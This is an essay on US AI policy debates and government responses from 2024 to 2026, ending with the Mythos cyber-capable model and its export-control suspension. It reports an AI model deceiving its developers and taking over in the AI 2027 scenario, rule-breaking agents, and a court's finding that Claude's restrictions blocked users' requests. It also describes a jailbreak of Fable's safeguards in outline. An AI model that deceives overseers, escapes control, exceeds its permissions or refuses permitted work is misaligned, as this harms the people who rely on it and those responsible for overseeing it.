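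Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The computing used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner expected somewhat more than that by the end of 2027, enough for a jump like the one from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, to GPT-4. He thought it plausible that models could then do the work of AI researchers. Companies could run millions of copies, fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and arrive at superintelligence. He argued that even a lead of months might then decide a war, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He concluded that the government should secure the laboratories and eventually run the effort to build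 superintelligence.

The trend in computing was well documented, but the step from more computing to a competent researcher was a guess. Aschenbrenner did take loss of control seriously. He wanted a large American lead partly so that the country could give up some of it to make the system safe.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a state project. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that if one state is close to superintelligence, its rivals face either domination or a disaster that spreads across borders, and will act before either happens. The rivals can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, in the last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,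 by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and concludes that an American Manhattan Project would invite sabotage. It recommends instead that states keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their armies. The analogy is weakest on detection, because everyone can see a missile launch, but a rival might not know how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, or might strike at one that is nowhere near.

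*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a story told month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, wrote it with four colleagues as one plausible course of events. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, at first making it 50 percent faster. By early 2027 the agents write code better than any person, and China steals one of the models. By September the newest model is speeding up research about fiftyfold. Then researchers find signs that it is deceiving them. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using it, with the Chinese project only months behind. In one ending they keep using it because they fear China, and the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other they slow down, bring in outside experts and build a model they can understand, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

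Evidence about who read these texts is thin. The newsletter writer TheZvi, in *AI #117*, names Ivanka Trump as a reader of *Situational Awareness*. She had recommended it publicly, but held no post in her father's second administration. The main link to *Superintelligence Strategy* is personal, as Kratsios used to work for Wang. Kratsios may well have heard the argument, but this does not show that he read the paper or agreed with it. Vance is the best-documented official reader of *AI 2027*.

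### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

In May 2025 Vance gave an interview in Rome to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, whom he introduced as the "herald of the apocalypse". Asked about the dangers of AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, but judging from the transcript of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

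Vance disagreed with the paper's timing. When Douthat suggested he was predicting "a relatively slow pace of change", Vance accepted the phrase. He did not expect AI to put three million truck drivers out of work, and he pointed out that banks employed more tellers after the cash machine than before it. He worried more that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other. He also feared a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account is safe and AI has made communications systems hostile or useless. He mentioned the paper right after saying this, so hacking may be what he remembered from it, though he had talked about cyber threats before. He did not describe the paper's central event, in which a company discovers that its own system is deceiving it.

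Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He himself mentioned the "arms race component". Vance replied that he did not know, because China might keep going and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Readers who wanted *AI 2027* to make a pause respectable could be disappointed by Vance's answer, since fear of China is what leads the committee to disaster in the first ending. Vance did not reject a pause, but he gave a condition that would make one hard. His answer fits what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. TheZvi read it hopefully, as an opening bid for a pause that China would join, but Vance made no such offer, and the administration did not propose a joint pause to Beijing that year.

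Vance did hope for help from the Catholic Church. He told Douthat that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, but that the Church was. A year later Pope Leo XIV published a document urging restraint in AI, and Vance called it "very profound". He admitted that he had read only "bits and pieces" and summaries, according to a news report that intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted as *Vance calls Pope Leo’s AI warnings ‘profound’*. Many officials probably read long texts this way, so the people who write the summaries have a good deal of influence.

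### Sacks against the "doomers"

Sacks made his fullest case in a post on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post. He wrote that "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the rest behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. Five American companies were competing hard, so no one company held all the power. He added that models could not set their own objectives and needed detailed prompts and people to check the results, so predictions of mass unemployment were overblown too.

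Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took the main point to be that competition was spreading power out. Sacks himself feared that a company and a state would join forces to censor and control people, which is easier if only one company leads. Krishnan went further that month, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proved wrong.

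Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead of the others by August 2025, and Kokotajlo pushed his own estimate for AGI back during that year. But neither *Situational Awareness* nor *AI 2027* had predicted that a company would pull far ahead by then. Both expected it to happen after AI could do most AI research, around 2027 or later, and companies could keep overtaking one another until that point. Sacks had shown that the take-off had not begun, but not that it would not happen.

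The argument about loss of control also does not depend on one company being ahead. Five companies can each build a system with the wrong goals, and each has less reason to wait for better safeguards if four others are close behind. The balance of power Sacks described keeps people safe only if people control the AI systems involved.

Sacks's claim about objectives now looks the weakest, given the rule-breaking agents of 2026 that Rendall and colleagues describe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral, but coding agents did spread. Sacks had allowed for surprises, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

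In October, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being afraid of what his industry was building, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Clark found the attack perplexing and told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei bypassed Sacks by aligning himself with Vance, Nolan (2025) writes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

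Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls it "a convenient line" to treat AI safety as a mere commercial tactic. The line spares the speaker from answering the argument. Many people who share Anthropic's worry have nothing to sell, and Sacks himself kept some technology investments under a White House ethics waiver. In November he went further and blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors linked to effective altruism, Roytburg (2025) reports. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). Donors had paid for a good deal of research and advocacy, but survey respondents can fear for their jobs without any donor's influence.

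### A plan for winning, with safety research inside

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he kept the institute as the companies' main contact for voluntary tests and told it to concentrate on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to examine foreign models for hidden flaws. Most of the testing continued, as it had in Britain, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier.

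The action plan that Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July. Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* identifies Dean Ball as the plan's main drafter. Ball had written a newsletter on AI policy, *Hyperdimensional*, while working at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He was a prominent critic of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. He joined OSTP in April 2025 and left in August. Unlike Sacks, he thought the government should prepare for the possibility that very powerful AI would arrive soon. The plan reflects his preference for measures that would be useful in any future.

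More than 10,000 people and organisations answered a public request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, and CSET finds many of their recommendations in it. CNAS's Michael Depp notes that the plan's proposal to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points mirrors one his group submitted in March 2025. That was early enough that it could have influenced the plan, but the idea was obvious and others may have proposed it too.

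Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, by then the national security adviser, signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). They compare AI to the space race and promise "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. They write that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The race they describe is for market share and general advantage. The plan does not use the words "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence".

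The later sections of America's AI Action Plan are less triumphant. The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, on three subjects. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, control research looks for ways to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong, and robustness research makes a model harder to trick. The plan justifies this work on military grounds, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Researchers who fear loss of control want the same three kinds of work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised these provisions.

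America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the developers. It adds that the risks found in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have soon. A government focused on rivalry therefore has its own reason to test American models.

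| Subject | Biden, 2022 to January 2025 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large training runs | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations | Abolished, with no replacement |
| Tests of frontier models | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, through CAISI |
| Orders of synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers had to use suppliers that screen orders | The plan proposes enforcement and checks on customers |
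| Chips for China | Export controls | Controls stay, with exceptions; the plan proposes location checks on chips and controls on parts for chip-making machines |
| Chips for other countries | A January 2025 rule rationed most of them | Cancelled; the government promotes exports |

Many entries in the last column were only intentions. CSET stresses that the plan's main items "are just that — proposals", though Trump signed three orders the same day to carry some of them out. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives CAISI no power to see a model that a company withholds or to delay one that fails a test. Biden had not solved this problem either, but he had required the largest developers to hand over their own test results.

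### When would a race justify speed?

The case for hurrying depends on what China is trying to do, how much a lead is worth and whether the winner could control what it builds. A little algebra shows how these fit together. Suppose that going faster raises America's chance of reaching very powerful AI first by Δ*p* and raises the chance of losing control by Δ*r*. Let *L* be the harm to America if China gets there first, and *C* the harm if nobody controls the result. Leaving smaller effects aside, speed is worth it only if

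Δ*p* × *L* > Δ*r* × *C*.

If hurrying adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 5 to the chance of disaster, it is the better choice as long as the harm from disaster, *C*, is less than four times the harm from losing, *L*. Vance talks of enslavement, which would make *L* almost as bad as *C*, so on those figures he should hurry. Someone who thinks China mainly wants AI in its factories would put *L* much lower and might reach the opposite conclusion with the same odds.

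Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is closer to that second position. In Douthat (2026), *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he finds it hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. DeepSeek had shown how quickly Chinese companies could catch up, and China's goals could change, though American speed may itself cause that change.

The administration's views were least consistent on the value of a lead. Sacks held that the top models were close in ability and that companies kept overtaking one another. If so, being six months ahead gives nobody a decisive weapon, and the strict argument for racing to superintelligence fails. If he was wrong and a fast take-off is possible, a short lead could be decisive, but people would also have the least time to notice and correct a dangerous system. He could not consistently dismiss the danger by ruling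 out a fast take-off and then justify the hurry by assuming one.

Officials did not behave as if they believed the strict version. In its plan, the administration encouraged companies to publish open models, which anyone in China can download. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had blocked in April, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. A government that expected the first superintelligence to defeat every army would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one. These choices make more sense if the prize is market share. Mallaby similarly suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. That version justifies power stations, exports and training for workers, but it gives no strong reason to skip a few weeks of safety tests, because adoption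 takes decades and so short a delay would not decide the contest.

Whether AI can be controlled matters most to people who expect superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI, interviewed by Bateman, thinks such a system could kill everyone whoever builds it, so America and China should stop it together. If he is right, Δ*p* has no value, because winning and losing have the same result. Aschenbrenner's answer was that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the dangerous moment and get the system under control. That is a serious argument for speed, but it works only if China cannot erase the lead by theft and the leading country is willing to give some of it up. The plan offered companies help with their security but did not require them to improve it, and Vance had told Douthat that he did not know whether the United States would give up any of its lead.

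## The Mythos model, April to August 2026: a demonstration brings back government review

By early March 2026 the Trump administration had fallen out with Anthropic over a military contract. The Pentagon, which Trump had renamed the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. When the talks failed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk". That label kept Claude out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for them. The government had never before applied it to an American business, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

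The Pentagon issued two designations against Anthropic under different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts (Breaking Defense, 2026), which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order to the other agencies, and struck the designation down in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that after a dispute about an operation abroad, the department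 could not be sure the model would work when needed. MeriTalk reports that in the meantime Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

The dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, not about superintelligence. But it left Anthropic with enemies in the administration, where Sacks had already accused the company of frightening people for profit. Officials therefore had more reason than usual to discount what Anthropic told them next.

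### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Almost every large program contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider crash a computer or take it over. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's makers do not yet know about, so called because they have had no days to fix it. It takes skill to find one, and more skill to turn it into an exploit, which is a working method of attack.

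Mythos could do both, often without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Defenders often postpone fixing minor flaws, which is much riskier when an attacker can combine them.

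Anthropic held the model back because it speeds up finding flaws far more than repairing them. Somebody still has to write a fix, test it and get hospitals and banks to install it. Anthropic reported in a technical post that over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired at the time of its announcement. Suppose a repair takes 90 days from discovery to installation. Giving defenders the model 30 days before attackers get it would cut the time attackers have to use each flaw from up to 90 days to up to 60.

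Anthropic therefore gave Mythos first to eleven partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The programmer Simon Willison thought this restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It could help only for a while, because Anthropic expected other models to catch up soon. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late May, Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos.

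Forecasts had made little impression on this administration. To be persuaded by *AI 2027*, an official has to accept a long series of events that have not happened, and Sacks could answer by pointing to what the models of 2025 could not do. Mythos was harder to dismiss because the engineers who maintain OpenBSD could confirm that the flaw in their code was real, whatever they thought of Anthropic or AGI. For many flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of its findings so that it could later prove it had not made them up. Civilian agencies also began testing the model themselves, despite the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

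The danger also fell within officials' existing jobs. A Treasury secretary can worry about thieves or hostile states breaking into banks without having a theory of superintelligence. Obama and Vance had both worried more about hackers than about runaway machines. Politicians of both parties had been ready for years to believe the argument about misuse, at least for cyberattacks, and they had now seen it demonstrated. Mythos was much weaker evidence about loss of control, because being very good at finding flaws on request does not show that a model would resist its owners.

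### From the Treasury to the chief of staff

On the day of the announcement, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting, who said the two men wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to OODA Loop. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which was already one of Anthropic's partners, could not come.

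Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed this meeting on television, which makes it better documented than most of what followed. The meeting was probably not an instant reaction to a press release, because an official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which retells a Politico report, said that the administration had known of Mythos since February.

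Ten days later, on 17 April, Bessent joined a White House meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. A Trump adviser told Axios' *Scoop* that the quarrels around Anthropic had become a nuisance, so Wiles was to hear Amodei out, decide what was nonsense and find a way forward. Both sides tried to keep the company's dispute with the Pentagon out of the meeting. Anthropic said afterwards that they had discussed cybersecurity, the American lead in AI, and AI safety, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

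Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that she became involved because she took Bessent's worries about the financial system seriously. She then helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. The timing also favored the argument, because Sacks, the adviser most likely to call it fear-mongering, had given up his White House post in late March.

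The administration's relations with Anthropic had improved only partly. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials thought the company lacked the computing power to serve them all, which Anthropic denied. Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

### Three camps and a postponed order

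In early May officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an executive order about testing models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the options ranged from a formal government review to a right to see each model first, without the power to block its release. Meanwhile the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

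Hassett publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before sale. That is a licensing system, and Wiles did not want one. She wrote on 6 May that Trump's administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Kahn takes this as a rebuke to Hassett.

*Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which two senior White House officials later described three camps. Both officials spoke anonymously, and people who describe camps among their colleagues usually present their own as the most reasonable. But the positions they described match what the named officials did.

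| People | What they feared | What they wanted | Legal power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Slower releases and a lost lead over China; voluntary tests that turn into licences | As little government involvement as possible | None; he had a seat on an advisory council and could telephone the president |
| Pete Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael | Models like Mythos reaching China or other rivals | Tighter limits on such models | Could shut a supplier out of military systems and contracts; could not stop a public release |
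| Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent | Attacks on banks, infrastructure and national security | A voluntary first look for the government | Wiles had none; Bessent had the Treasury's powers over finance, but none over releasing a model |

One official called Wiles "very much concerned", which would put her a little closer to the Pentagon than the table suggests. At the Pentagon, Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how his own forces could use AI and more limits on who else could have it. These aims were consistent, since both would help a military that expects to fight a rival.

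Nobody in the table could order a company to withdraw a model from the public. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, came closest because he controlled export licences, but the officials did not mention him.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led much of the drafting. His office coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy from inside the White House. From late April his staff met the large AI companies, separately and together, and asked their representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. According to one source, the draft did not go through the usual process in which departments comment on one another's proposals. Departments still argued over who should lead on evaluating models. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep that role, and the intelligence agencies wanted it too. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to secret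 information or the most advanced knowledge of hacking.

Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure, according to unnamed officials quoted in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering in his work. They disagreed partly over who was in charge, since no law assigned responsibility for a model like Mythos. Bessent had better contacts among the people at risk, but Cairncross's office was supposed to coordinate the response.

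Trump was to sign the order on 21 May. Under the draft, companies could submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, and technology executives were on their way to the ceremony when Trump called it off. He told reporters he disliked parts of the order and did not want anything "that's going to get in the way of" America's lead over China.

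Sacks had telephoned the president that day and told him that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier in the week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also called the president. Both were building models that the order might have covered.

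The evidence for influence is much stronger here than in most of the earlier episodes. The order was ready and the signing was hours away when Sacks, who held no office with any legal power, undid weeks of work with a telephone call. Several accounts agree that he made the call, and Trump's stated reason matches what Sacks generally argued.

He did not speak for all of Trump's supporters. That week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other loyalists had signed an open letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured such tests. The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the questions, but in other polls too, most Republicans said they were worried about AI.

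### The order of 2 June

PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on the subject less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony. It is not clear who persuaded him. One official had predicted that somebody would talk it through with him and he would find it logical.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly concerns defending government networks and repairing software. The Treasury, for example, was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share out the work of finding and fixing flaws. Section 3 sets out the review of new models:

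1. Security agencies devise secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and fix the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
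4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to improve their defences before everybody else has it.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework.

Sacks appears to have won a concession, as the period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The final text also includes a denial that section 3 authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though this may already have been in the May draft. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) records that the White House insisted it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The intelligence agencies had won the argument with Commerce, whose standards institute, the parent of CAISI, only has to be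 consulted.

Biden's computing threshold was a guess at what a model could do. Trump's order replaces the guess with a measurement, which is better if the tests are good. A model trained with little computing power but skilled at hacking would count, while a huge but harmless one would not. But the tests cover only cyberattacks, the one danger officials had seen demonstrated. They leave out loss of control, as well as biological weapons, which had worried both Biden's staff and the drafters of Trump's own action plan.

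### Ninety minutes in June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with safeguards to keep it from helping hackers. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had also let American and British government testers attack the safeguards before the release.

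Researchers at Amazon then found what they described as a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested that he tell Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about other companies' models too. According to Axios, however, Amazon called officials to share a report, and at least five other companies called as well.

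Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government punished Anthropic. This made Jassy more persuasive than a rival would have been, but it does not show whether he was right about the danger.

The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and the newest Mythos, and would not explain the threat. Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

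The letter required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use the two models. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not bar Americans from using a model that the government considered too dangerous for a bank in an allied country. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to shut out everybody.

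Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to an AI model unprecedented. Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls under Lutnick, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

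Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, that the flaws it found were minor, and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, agreed that defenders ordinarily ask this of a model. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and the government never published its own assessment. A source who knew the government's thinking complained of the company's "lack of seriousness" and said that it could have avoided everything by pausing access while it looked into the problem.

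The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Yet some officials had been worrying about it for weeks. They had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

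The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, officials already had the measure in mind and some wanted to use it, so Jassy's call better explains why the government acted on 12 June than why it acted at all. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, although this one was open for only about a day.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter restoring access to Mythos for an approved list of organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Researchers use the word in a different sense.

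In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither side explained what had become safer. Anthropic had said from the start that no developer could protect a model against every jailbreak, so the government must have accepted less than complete protection.

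### Evidence or access?

A charitable reading is that the government learned as it should, because officials who disliked AI regulation saw a new capability, checked it and changed course. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic, shut out by the Pentagon, used an alarming product to gain access elsewhere in government. One American official took the second view, telling Axios in April, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," and adding, "They're succeeding."

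The dates are consistent with the official's view. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic by early March, the company announced Mythos in April, and ten days later Amodei met with the president's chief of staff. In its announcement, Anthropic offered to help federal, state and local officials and argued that the United States needed a decisive lead in AI, an argument this White House liked. Another official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models. Fear of what Mythos could do helped Anthropic in a way that an earlier essay about AI's dangers had not.

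But the official was anonymous and plainly hostile, and the remark concerns Anthropic's motives, which matter less because the flaws were real. The makers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux repaired the ones Anthropic described. The theory also doesn't explain why some officials who had no wish to help Anthropic took Mythos so seriously. Hegseth and Michael were not a sympathetic audience, and the NSA wanted to restrict the company's sales. If Anthropic had a plan, it worked badly, because within two months officials had limited who could use its best model and then forced the model off the market. That doesn't prove there was no plan, but it does show that the company could not control how officials responded to the alarm.

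A better test is how the government treated GPT-5.5, a similar model from OpenAI. If officials were responding to the capability, they should have treated it much like Mythos. But Kahn reports that in May they paid far less attention to who got access to GPT-5.5, though it was almost as good at hacking. An official told Axios in June that no other model met the bar Mythos had set, but that is hard to reconcile with the British tests. Dislike of Anthropic, or distrust after the argument over its list of partners, probably explains at least some of the difference.

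In late June the government began treating OpenAI much as it had treated Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that the government had not singled Anthropic out. The request is certainly evidence that officials' concern extended beyond one company. OpenAI already had access to Trump, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside him at a summit nine days earlier.

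The evidence persuaded officials that they had to act on AI and cyberattacks, and their relationship with Anthropic affected how harshly they acted and against whom. The company probably had mixed motives for seeing Bessent. It wanted its customers and reputation back, and it also had a model that would have been reckless to release.

### A licence by another name

According to RANE (2026), OpenAI went along with the arrangement for GPT-5.6 but did not want it to become "the long-term default". Altman called the restriction bad news. On 8 July the administration approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

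That left-leaning think tank says the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank friendlier to the technology industry, agrees. Its writer had expected the June order to introduce compulsory approval indirectly and thought events had confirmed this. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had welcomed Trump's promise to leave AI alone told Politico that his improvised interventions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

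The charge was literally true of Anthropic for eighteen days. The company needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it went ahead without one. OpenAI was under no such order. Two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, it agreed to a request to hold back its product. By then an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so OpenAI's decision was not entirely voluntary.

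The administration's defence is that the order of 2 June creates no licensing requirement. This is also true, but the order's denial applies only to section 3. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the order could not lawfully have introduced licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Lutnick already had an existing statute, the export law, so he did not use section 3 on 12 June.

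It is unclear whether that statute allows what he did. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the law for software that people use over the internet and courts have treated published code as a form of speech. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and a long lawsuit with its best products offline might have cost it more than it could win. The threat can therefore work even if a court would rule for the companies.

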